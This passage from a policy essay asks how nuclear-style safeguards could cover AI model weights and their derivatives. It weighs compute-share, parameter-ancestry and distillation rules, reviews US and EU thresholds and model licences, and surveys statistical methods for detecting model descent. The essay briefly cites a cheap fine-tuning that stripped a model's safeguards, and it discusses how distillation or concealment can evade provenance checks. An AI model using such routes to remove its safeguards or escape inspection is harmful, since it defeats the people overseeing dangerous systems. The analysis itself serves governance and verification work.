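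The same researchers also found that licences tended to become more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes departing from the parent's terms. This finding matters more for inherited duties, because a licence can work as a private version of such a duty by requiring derivatives to keep its terms. Developers who ignore a licence today might also ignore a treaty obligation, though a government can punish people more severely than most model developers can.

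Use is concentrated, which partly answers this objection. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 percent of Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries that compress and adapt other developers' models. One, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the last year of the study. Inspectors could start with Hugging Face and a few such intermediaries.

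But a model's popularity is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and an army would not publish its copy. The numbers are a strong argument against covering every derivative of an open model, but a much weaker one against covering unpublished weights, which fewer organisations hold.

### Training still needs machines

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and the few companies that now dominate production may lose their lead. Gomes mentions one smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

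Supporters of compute control reply that training is a physical process, even if its product is not physical. Ansari writes that inspectors could look for the high, sustained power use of large training runs, and could use infrared images to detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. In one set of tests, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Those tests assumed a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the training.

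This reply works well for the original training run but badly for the army's copy. Training BLOOM, a large language model, drew about 150 kilowatts continuously. The 16 chips that could train the army's copy in less than a week might draw around 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary server room.

### Controlling chips and large training runs

Gomes would accept that weights spread and would regulate the hardware instead, through an international body with some of the IAEA's functions. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a threshold and report regularly to an authority. Offline military systems could use licences that expire unless renewed.

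The main advantage is that inspectors would again have physical objects to count. They would not need to work out which model was derived from which. Most hobbyists would fall below the threshold. The approach would also cover a powerful new model that was not derived from any model on a declared list.

Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Ansari describes an on-chip design for metering computation that would take up less than 1 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, but says on-chip metering still needs research. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use.

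Even with that equipment, a threshold high enough to spare ordinary users would miss the army's copy. Gomes recognises the general problem and cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

Gomes's proposal to tie the most capable models to authorised machines might stop the army from running its copy elsewhere. But it restricts the model as well as the chip, so it brings back part of the approach that compute control was supposed to replace.

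Kahn and Horowitz doubt that chip controls can last and prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Common standards could make civilian AI safer, but they would be unlikely to detect an army's copy of a model. ICAO's founding convention does not apply to military aircraft.

### Covering all advanced AI in a state

The second alternative would follow INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, and ignore a model's ancestry. A state would declare all its advanced models and the places where it trains or runs them. Neither Gomes nor Kahn and Horowitz propose this for AI, so any details are hypothetical.

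Such an agreement would avoid arguments about how much distillation makes one model the descendant of another, and it would not give any supplier state a veto. It would also close the loophole for public models, because the army's model would count whether it was built from declared weights, from downloaded weights or from scratch.

The outcome would depend on how "advanced" was defined. A definition based on training compute that counted only the latest run would again fail to cover the army's copy. One based on abilities would legally cover it, but inspectors would face Rost's problem of showing what a model cannot do.

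Inspectors would also have to find the fine-tuned copy. Uranium processing leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse, but fine-tuning leaves no such trace outside the computers involved. An army that kept its copy on one drive and used a small, undeclared cluster could probably hide it unless someone talked or an intelligence service found out. A rule based on a model's descent has the same weakness, but it gives inspectors a specific parent model to compare with any copy they find.

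## How much inheritance should make a model a covered derivative

A rule based on descent needs a point at which a model stops counting as a descendant. The illustrative clause sets no minimum, so a company that used a declared model to tidy a few pages of training text would have to report any model it trained on that text.

Governments and companies have already drawn lines of this kind for other purposes. The United States wrote one into its export controls in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. The European Union uses one, and model licences contain several.

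### The American export rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created export category 4E091 for model weights. If an unpublished model had taken at least 10^26 operations to train, sending its weights to any other country required a licence. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied destinations, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse the rest.

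The count of operations included fine-tuning and any other later training, so splitting a large run into several small ones would not have helped a developer avoid coverage, although it would under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

The bureau also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad if the training used advanced chips that American export law already covered. The rule extended to foreign models that someone had later fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise modified, and it set no minimum share of inheritance. If a laboratory in Brazil had trained a model on such chips with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tuned it on Chinese chips outside American control, the weights would still have needed an American licence. The IAEA's rule for material that "has been" in a safeguarded facility works similarly.

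The bureau exempted published weights. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently.

A developer could also train published weights further, up to a limit, and keep the result private. The rule's preamble sets the limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, "whichever is higher". Some published summaries give lower figures of 10^25 operations or 10 percent. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explains that a private model built on an open one came under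 control once its further training exceeded the limit.

Suppose the best published model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a company trained it with another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but the company would need no licence because the additional training is under the preamble's limit, which would be 2.25 × 10^25. The company would need a licence under the lower figures.

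The discrepancy never mattered in practice because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It promised a replacement and issued guidance on chips. Exporters might need a licence, for example, if they knew that a buyer in China would use chips to train a model for military intelligence. Ordinary export law, including sanctions, still applies to unpublished weights, but no American rule now in force appears to specify how much further training changes a derivative's status.

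### The European test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, though this threshold is only indicative.

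The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation for a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations for a model with 10^12 parameters, but only 6 × 10^18 for a model with 10^9. A fixed compute limit between those two figures would cover the larger model but not the smaller one, although both were trained on the same amount of new data.

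If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

An earlier draft was much stricter. It set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A civilian company that trained a model as much as the army in the opening example would have exceeded it twice over. The European Commission's *General FAQ* now states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and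 has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The European test determines when a model has changed enough to be treated as new, whereas a rule on inherited duties would set how much change frees it from its parent's obligations. In Europe, a large modification therefore adds another party with duties. A modifier who becomes the provider usually has to document only the changes. But if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk.

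The test also applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. When the original developer fine-tunes, merges, compresses or distils its own model, the Commission generally treats the result as a later stage of the same model, regardless of how much computation the change took. An AI agreement could treat a state's own derivatives the same way. The original declaration would then cover the army's copy, and nobody would need to measure what it inherited.

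### What licences attach to derivatives

Model licences mostly attach terms to the act of using the model, with no minimum amount. They differ in how they treat distillation.

Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models (2024) requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the licence. A developer who uses Llama's outputs to train and release another model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The earlier licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using outputs to improve other language models.

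Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models (2025) go further. They count a model as a derivative if it was trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma, and anyone who distributes such a model must pass on Google's use restrictions. The outputs themselves do not count as derivatives.

Other developers ask for much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. DeepSeek also expressly allowed distillation. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI, by contrast, does not publish the weights of its leading models, and its terms of use forbid customers from using the models' outputs to develop competing models.

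These terms show that a rule on distillation can be written in a sentence or two, but they do not show whether developers obey it.

### A declared model and three descendants

Suppose a state declares an unpublished model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Developers then make three models from it:

- a fine-tune, which takes another 10^23 operations;
- an equal merge, which averages the declared weights with those of an undeclared model that also took 5 × 10^26 operations;
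- a student, which a developer trains from scratch with 2 × 10^24 operations on the declared model's outputs.

The table applies each test as if it were in force and covered the declared model. It assumes that a different developer makes each derivative and that no published model is as capable as the declared one.

| Test | Fine-tune | Equal merge | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Licence needed | Licence probably needed | No licence needed |
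| EU one-third test | Modifier does not become a provider | Depends on whether the other parent's training counts | Presumably a new model with its own provider |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Licence passes on | Licence passes on | Name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 terms | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative if made to perform like the original |

The fine-tune is far below the European threshold, which for this parent is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Even if the parent's training compute were secret and the modifier had to use the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, the fine-tune would reach only 3 percent of it.

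The student model falls outside the American rule because its own training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. In Europe, the Commission excludes the teacher's training when it counts a student's compute towards the systemic-risk threshold. It also excludes the compute used to generate training text that is public, but it counts the compute used to generate private text, including text that the developer discards.

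Suppose a teacher with 2 trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of text to train a student with 33 billion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per teacher parameter, so generating all the text takes 4 × 10^25 operations. Training the student on it takes another 2 × 10^24. If the developer keeps the text private, both amounts count toward the student's total of 4.2 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that the student poses systemic risk. If the text is public, only the 2 × 10^24 counts and the presumption does not apply, although the student is the same.

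### A 0.3 share of inherited compute

The 0.3 ratio at which the IAEA covers all the plutonium from a mixed reactor suggests a different test. Its AI counterpart, which is only an illustration here, would cover a model if at least 0.3 of the computation behind it came from a declared model:

inherited share = declared compute / (declared compute + added compute)

The fine-tune's inherited share is 5 × 10^26 / 5.001 × 10^26, or 99.98 percent, so the rule covers it. A descendant would fall outside the rule only if its further training used more than 7/3 of the original compute, about 1.17 × 10^27 operations. That is seven times the amount at which the European test would make the modifier a provider.

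A small run, which would escape a threshold on the latest training run, leaves the inherited share high.

Developers could not take a fine-tuned model out of the agreement altogether by making the fine-tuning run larger, as long as the agreement also had an ordinary threshold for new declarations. If states declare every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a descendant of one of those models would need at least 2.3 × 10^26 more operations to bring its inherited share below 0.3. It would then have to be declared in its own right.

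For the merge, simple addition gives a share of 0.5. But the parents of a merge usually share an ancestor. If both models were built from one base that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, addition counts the base twice. Counting it once gives a total of 6 × 10^26 operations, and the declared model's history accounts for 0.83 of that total.

The share of compute also ignores the proportions of a merge. If a developer gave the declared model a weighting of 1 percent, the result would be nearly identical to the other parent, but simple addition would still give a declared share of 0.5. Counting the weighting instead creates the opposite problem, because a developer could average the equal merge with the undeclared model once more and reduce the declared share to 0.25, which is below the line, without any training.

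Whether the student is covered depends on what counts as inherited. The next table compares a version of the same student that learns only from the declared model's text with one that gets a tenth of its text from that model.

| What counts as inherited | All text from declared model | One tenth of text from declared model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 0% | 0% |
| Share of training text | 100% | 10% |
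| Operations used to generate the text | 95% | 67% |
| All of the declared model's training | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The last method gives the same result for both versions, and would give 99.6 percent even if the student had learned from one sentence. The share of training text is easier to defend as a measure, but a small amount of text can have a large effect, as in the ten-example experiment that Gomes cites.

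If the test applies over several generations, it also matters which operations count as inherited. Suppose a developer adds 5 × 10^26 operations to the declared model, giving an inherited share of 0.5, and then wants to keep training until the result is no longer covered. If only the declared model's original 5 × 10^26 operations count as inherited, another 6.7 × 10^26 is enough. If the whole intermediate model counts because it is itself covered, as plutonium is under the IAEA rules, the developer needs another 2.3 × 10^27. The second rule would be harder to escape, but it would also treat a developer's own work as inherited from someone else.

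The other choice is how to treat models below the line. In the equivalent nuclear case, the IAEA would safeguard only part of the plutonium. Nobody can safeguard part of a model, but an agreement could apply only some of the duties, so that a developer had to report such a model but did not need consent to modify or transfer it.

Inspectors would also have less precise numbers than they have for reactor fuel. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 percent. If a developer reports an inherited share of 0.25, but the parent took 30 percent more compute than estimated and the added training took 30 percent less, the true share is 0.38. As a precaution, an agreement could require evidence from training records whenever the reported share was near 0.3.

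### Abilities, parameters and purposes

Compute share measures how much work went into a model's ancestors, which is only indirectly related to what the model can do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) study a more direct approach for the European Commission's research service in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. In the abstract, they propose comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or individual answers, or using proxies such as the compute and data that went into the change. The European Commission (2025) says the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines.

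The two direct methods can give different results. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly have the same overall score, but if they get entirely different questions wrong, one is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 100.

Such tests could help decide whether a derivative needs a new inspection, but they would be a bad way to decide whether it still has inherited duties. The army's copy sorts intercepted messages much better than its parent, so a large enough change in behaviour might make it count as new and release it from the declaration. Retraining that made a model worse at everything else would also help it count as new. A change in abilities should therefore only ever add scrutiny.

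Parameter ancestry is simpler because it needs no estimate of compute. A model is a descendant if its developer started from a declared model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging or compressing them. This matches what developers normally mean when they say one model is based on another. It would also cover the merge with a 1 percent weighting, which seems excessive, but a minimum weighting for merges could exclude such cases.

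The rule's larger weakness is that developers can avoid it through distillation. In the example, training a student model outside the rule's scope would take only 0.4 percent of the compute that went into the original, plus the compute needed to generate the text. The rule could also miss fine-tunes stored as a separate file of additional weights, because that file may contain none of the declared parameters. The IAEA's phrase "in or by the use of" would cover such a file, and a rule for models should cover it too.

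A declared purpose would be the easiest test to apply, since the developer would just state what the derivative was for, but it would also be the easiest to cheat. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern, and that a system built for a low-risk use may later move to a high-risk one. For example, a model that sorts customer complaints by urgency could also sort intercepted messages. Purpose is more useful for deciding which covered derivatives need consent than for deciding which derivatives to cover.

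Parameter ancestry looks like the best basic rule because it depends on what the developer did. The share of compute could then be used to exempt models whose developers did most of the work themselves. Distillation needs a separate rule.

### Text that models have already written

Such a rule is difficult because AI output is all over the web. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text, and 1 percent of them are a declared model's answers, posted online by its customers. The company has trained on 100 billion tokens of the declared model's output without querying it, and probably without knowing which tokens they were. If any use of output counts, the company's model is covered. So is every other model trained on similar text, and each of these adds more covered output to the web.

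A minimum share would exclude this company. But the company would have to estimate how much of its text came from declared models, and nobody can do this reliably for ordinary web pages. The Commission gives the same reason for not counting the compute used to generate public synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text.

Exempting public text creates a loophole, because a developer could generate 10 trillion tokens, post them on an obscure website and then train on them. So the exemption should not apply to text that the developer or a collaborator generated or published for training.

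Google's test for Gemma, which is whether the developer used the outputs to make a model perform similarly, excludes accidental use more directly. But a developer could avoid it by distilling only one dangerous ability and leaving the student unlike its teacher in every other way. A workable rule might cover a student if its developer deliberately obtained a declared model's outputs for training and used them either to imitate the model generally or to transfer an ability on the agreement's list. This rule would depend on intent and training records, so it would cover fewer students than a rule based on any use of outputs, but it would not apply to the rest of the industry.

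### Dilution, consumption and obsolescence

The nuclear grounds for ending safeguards, such as consumption and dilution, fit models badly.

Running a model does not use up its weights the way a reactor uses up plutonium. Deleting every copy is the nearest equivalent, though it more closely resembles making nuclear material irrecoverable. If a derivative survives, deleting its parent should not end the duties that apply to the derivative, just as safeguards on separated plutonium can continue after they end on the uranium it came from.

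Further training dilutes a model's inherited share but usually makes the model stronger, whereas diluting uranium makes it less useful for weapons. A model whose inherited share fell to 0.29 after another 1.2 × 10^27 operations might have all of its parent's dangerous abilities and some new ones. Falling below 0.3 should therefore end only the duties that came from the parent, and the new model would need its own declaration.

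Both governments have provided for AI models becoming obsolete, which has no real nuclear counterpart because plutonium stays useful for thousands of years. The American rule exempted unpublished models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker model when they could download a stronger one for free. As published models improved, the exemption would have automatically covered more models.

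The European version instead compares a model with the most advanced models, a standard that the Commission expects to rise. A provider can argue that its model does not meet this standard. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated the model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Safeguards that the provider has added are not grounds for removing a model from the class. This rule would also make sense for an AI agreement, because further training can remove such safeguards.

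When deciding whether a model's duties should end, it makes more sense to compare it with published models than with the most capable ones. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if a closed laboratory builds a better one, but controlling it achieves little once an equally capable model is public. But the American rule measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a specialised copy might have ordinary scores on those and still be unusually good at one dangerous task. An agreement would therefore have to compare models on each ability on its list.

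Age alone should not reduce the inherited share. If old compute were discounted at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the declared model's 5 × 10^26 operations would count as only 6.2 × 10^24 after four years. A descendant trained with another 1.4 × 10^25 operations could then fall outside the rule. Because that amount is well below a declaration threshold of 10^26, neither test would cover the descendant, even though it would keep most of what it had inherited.

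## Whether a model's descent can be detected

A rule based on parameter ancestry is only useful if an inspector can check where a model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that demonstrate ways to do this. All such tests need some access to the suspect model, so none can reveal a copy that inspectors don't know about. Getting access to a secret military system is a separate problem. What a test can show depends on whether the inspector has the suspect's weights, only its answers, or its training records.

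### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random numbers, and developers who start separately draw different ones. Traces of these numbers persist in the model. *Transformers Are Born Biased*, a 2026 paper, trained small models on about 10 billion tokens and found such traces at every stage it checked.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are related by trying to reject the null hypothesis that their weights are statistically independent, as they would be if the models had been trained from separately drawn random weights.

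The test relies on the "hidden units" in each layer of a network. A layer has thousands of units, and their numbering is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 still looks like the original unit 17. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and write each one as a table with one row of weights per unit.
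2. Measure how similar every row in one table is to every row in the other.
3. Pair off the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate the rank correlation *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's.
5. Convert *r* to a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

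Suppose a layer has five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2 and 3 with units of the same number but swaps 4 and 5. The correlation is then *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Random pairing would give a correlation this high about 4 percent of the time. With thousands of units, chance could not plausibly produce one this high.

The p-values are exact if the declared model's training treated all units alike, as standard methods do. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained, so inspectors can avoid a false accusation without trusting that model's developer.

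Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent of the amount used for its ancestor Llama 2. This exceeds the European Commission's one-third threshold, so a model's descent can be easy to detect even when the model is legally new in Europe.

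An owner may try to hide a model's descent, and the exact test is not designed to withstand that. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which also works when the two models have different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should be. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the pruned Llama 3.2-3B.

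### Error rates, merges and shared ancestors

Other methods compare different features of the weights or the network's internal activity. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared five methods on one benchmark, with each threshold set to give false alarms on 1 percent of unrelated pairs.

| What the method compares | Related pairs detected |
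|---|---|
| Responses of the network's gradients to small changes in the input | 37.4% |
| Internal activity on the same inputs | 63.4% |
| Directions of the weights | 94.3% |
| Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| Alignment of the tables that represent words | 100% |

The last method is Zhang and Goldstein's own. They also used it to recognise a small Qwen model after replacing its vocabulary and training it on 12 billion more tokens.

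Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model file of about 15 gigabytes. It found the right parent for all 13 derivatives in their test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. These samples are small enough that the actual false-positive rate could be nearly 3 percent and the detection rate only about 80 percent.

The tools also miss different cases. SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model that its developers built from layers of the 32-layer Mistral-7B. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match because the numbers of layers differed, but Zhang and Goldstein's method showed that SOLAR consisted of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24.

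Merges leave especially informative traces. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so any sample of the merged model's weights combines the parents in the same proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate these proportions by finding the mixture of candidate parents that best fits the sample. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

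An inspector could use this to enforce a minimum weighting for merges, but probably not one as low as 1 percent, because the largest error in this example was 0.011. The inspector would also need a list of candidates that includes the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, their method gave one of that model's grandparents a weighting of 0.44.

Zhu and colleagues' test can detect that two models are related, but not whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. Suppose a state fine-tunes a public model and declares the result, while its army fine-tunes the same public model. The test would correctly report that the two are related, even though the army's model does not descend from the declared one. Inspectors would also need to compare both with the public model. Two models can even count as related because their developers happened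 to start from the same random numbers.

Tests that compare weights also fail to detect distillation into a separately initialised model. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled this way as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

### When inspectors can only ask questions

If the developer offers a suspect model only as an online service, inspectors can compare its answers with those of the declared model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) makes this comparison using a set of control models, which serve a similar purpose to the declared model but are not ancestors of the suspect model.

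1. Send the same random prompts to all the models and record the first token of each answer.
2. Calculate *μ*, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the declared model give the same token.
3. Calculate the same share for the suspect and each control model.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the declared model no more often than with that control.
5. Report descent only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every control, after adjusting the thresholds for the number of comparisons.

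Suppose the suspect model's outputs match the declared model's on 420 of 1,000 prompts and those of the closest of ten controls on 350. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives *z* = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0006. This is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the strictest threshold for ten comparisons, so the test indicates descent. If the closest control had matched on 400 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.18, and the test would not indicate descent.

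Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were true derivatives. The choice of controls mattered greatly. With only four random controls on the more varied of the two collections, fewer than 10 percent of the reported relationships were correct.

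On that collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 percent, but the share of findings that were correct fell from 95 to 92 percent. This share fell because rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that two models are unusually similar, and a larger sample also picks up similarities that have nothing to do with descent. In 7 to 11 percent of cases, a derivative agreed more with some other model than with its real parent, and using more prompts would not correct that.

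*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an example of this ambiguity. The company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 and has not named a base model for it. Across 96 questions, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest match. The paper concludes that the two answer alike, which does not prove that either came from the other.

Answer-based tests are also unreliable at identifying the right member of a model family. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The actual parent ranked first for only one of the five and second for the rest. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the top candidate was a larger model from the same family.

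Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer is not trying to evade the test, and *Stemma* (2026), another answer-based method, makes the same assumption. This assumption may be reasonable for a company that ignored a licence, but less so for an army that has broken a treaty.

### Traces that a teacher leaves

A distilled model's teacher does not necessarily stand out in its answers. *TokenPrint* also measured how often various models chose the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, which belongs to the same family as R1. Two of the distilled Qwen models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 85 percent of the time, as did an InternLM model from another developer. Two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed 86 percent of the time.

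The owner of a teacher model can make detection easier by marking its outputs. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the teacher slightly favours green ones. A student trained on enough of this text may also favour them. The null hypothesis is that the student's token choices are independent of the key. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should produce about 500 green tokens in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be nearly four standard deviations above the expected number.

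*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) measured marks of this kind in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The most detectable mark scored about 65 before compression and 66 after the weights were reduced to four bits each. Further training is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which marks learned from a teacher model did not reliably survive it. Merging a marked model with an unmarked one also weakens marks that an owner plants directly. *FPEdit* (2025) found that fewer of these marks survived as the unmarked model's share of the merge increased, although the marks tested produced no false positives.

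Marking is useful to a company that wants to catch outsiders copying its model. In the opening example, one state controls both the teacher model and any student model its army might make, so it has little reason to use marking.

A student can also inherit traits from text that seems unrelated to them. In an experiment published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite, an effect the researchers called "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

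Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with separate random starts. They also showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, so a shared start might matter. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training text, model size and architecture, and found that the effect did not require teacher and student to share any of them. If a shared start were necessary, an inherited trait would be a clue to common ancestry as well as distillation.

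The cause of subliminal learning is still disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. The inheritance is also imprecise, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can strengthen related preferences in the student.

This research is a good reason not to assume that filtered training text is free of the teacher model's influence. It is much less useful for detecting descent, because many unrelated models might share a trait such as a preference for cats, and an inspector would have to know in advance which trait to look for.

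### Checking the training records

Training records can include the training text and the source of each part of it, so they could reveal distillation that a model's weights and answers do not. The records are useful only if inspectors can tell whether they are genuine.

One approach, called proof of learning, is to repeat parts of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data, the order in which the model saw it and the settings. An inspector then does the following:

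1. Check that the final saved weights match the model under inspection.
2. Check that the first saved weights are a fresh random draw, and not a copy of another model.
3. Choose some intervals at random and rerun the training from the start of each.
4. Measure the distance between the rerun weights and the saved ones.
5. Compare that distance with the small differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a run on different hardware.

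The test statistic is the distance in the fourth step. The null hypothesis is that the records are true, in which case only such small differences remain. Failing to reject it doesn't prove that the records are true, since a false part may lie in an interval the inspector didn't rerun.

Suppose a developer has saved 1,000 intervals and falsified 50. An inspector who reruns 60 at random has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one false interval, but only a 6 percent chance if just one is false. The second step is therefore especially valuable, because a fine-tuned copy presented as an original model has a false beginning.

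The computation needed to rerun part of a model's training depends on the size of the original run. Rerunning 6 percent of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^25 operations, which is a very large training run in itself. The army's fine-tuning run is small enough for an inspector to repeat in full, but the army would first have to hand over the records. Repeating a run also does not show whether the developer carried out others.

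Records also cannot show how the developer obtained the training text. If the files label a teacher model's answers as human writing, the rerun will still match. An inspector would need separate evidence, such as logs from the computers that ran the teacher.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Publishing a model's weights does not always settle whether it was derived from another model. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, which it had trained on its own Ascend chips, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

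The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), used the fourth method in the table above. The method uses four kinds of attention matrices, the tables of weights that control how a model relates the words in a text to each other. For each kind, it calculates the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The researchers then measured how closely the curves of two models correlated.

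For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a documented common origin also had high similarity scores, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design to a "mixture of experts" like Pangu's, in which only part of the network handles each token.

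zhangxinyue (2025) reported another piece of evidence, a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. A notice like this shows that the developers reused code, but it says nothing about where the weights came from.

Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained Pangu from scratch, not by continuing to train another company's model, and had properly licensed and marked the open-source components in its code. By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it, though an archived copy remained.

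The correlation of 0.927 is serious evidence, especially because the same method later detected 99.2 percent of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so the gap between 0.927 and the ordinary range is smaller than the figures for unrelated models suggest. An average correlation is also not a p-value, and the paper did not establish how often unrelated models would score above 0.9.

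Nobody has publicly settled whether Pangu was derived from another model. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still listed it among models of unclear origin. Bin Adil and Aamir blame the lack of a neutral party able to repeat the analysis. An inspectorate could have done that, and could also have asked Huawei for the first saved weights from its training run.

### False alarms when derivatives are rare

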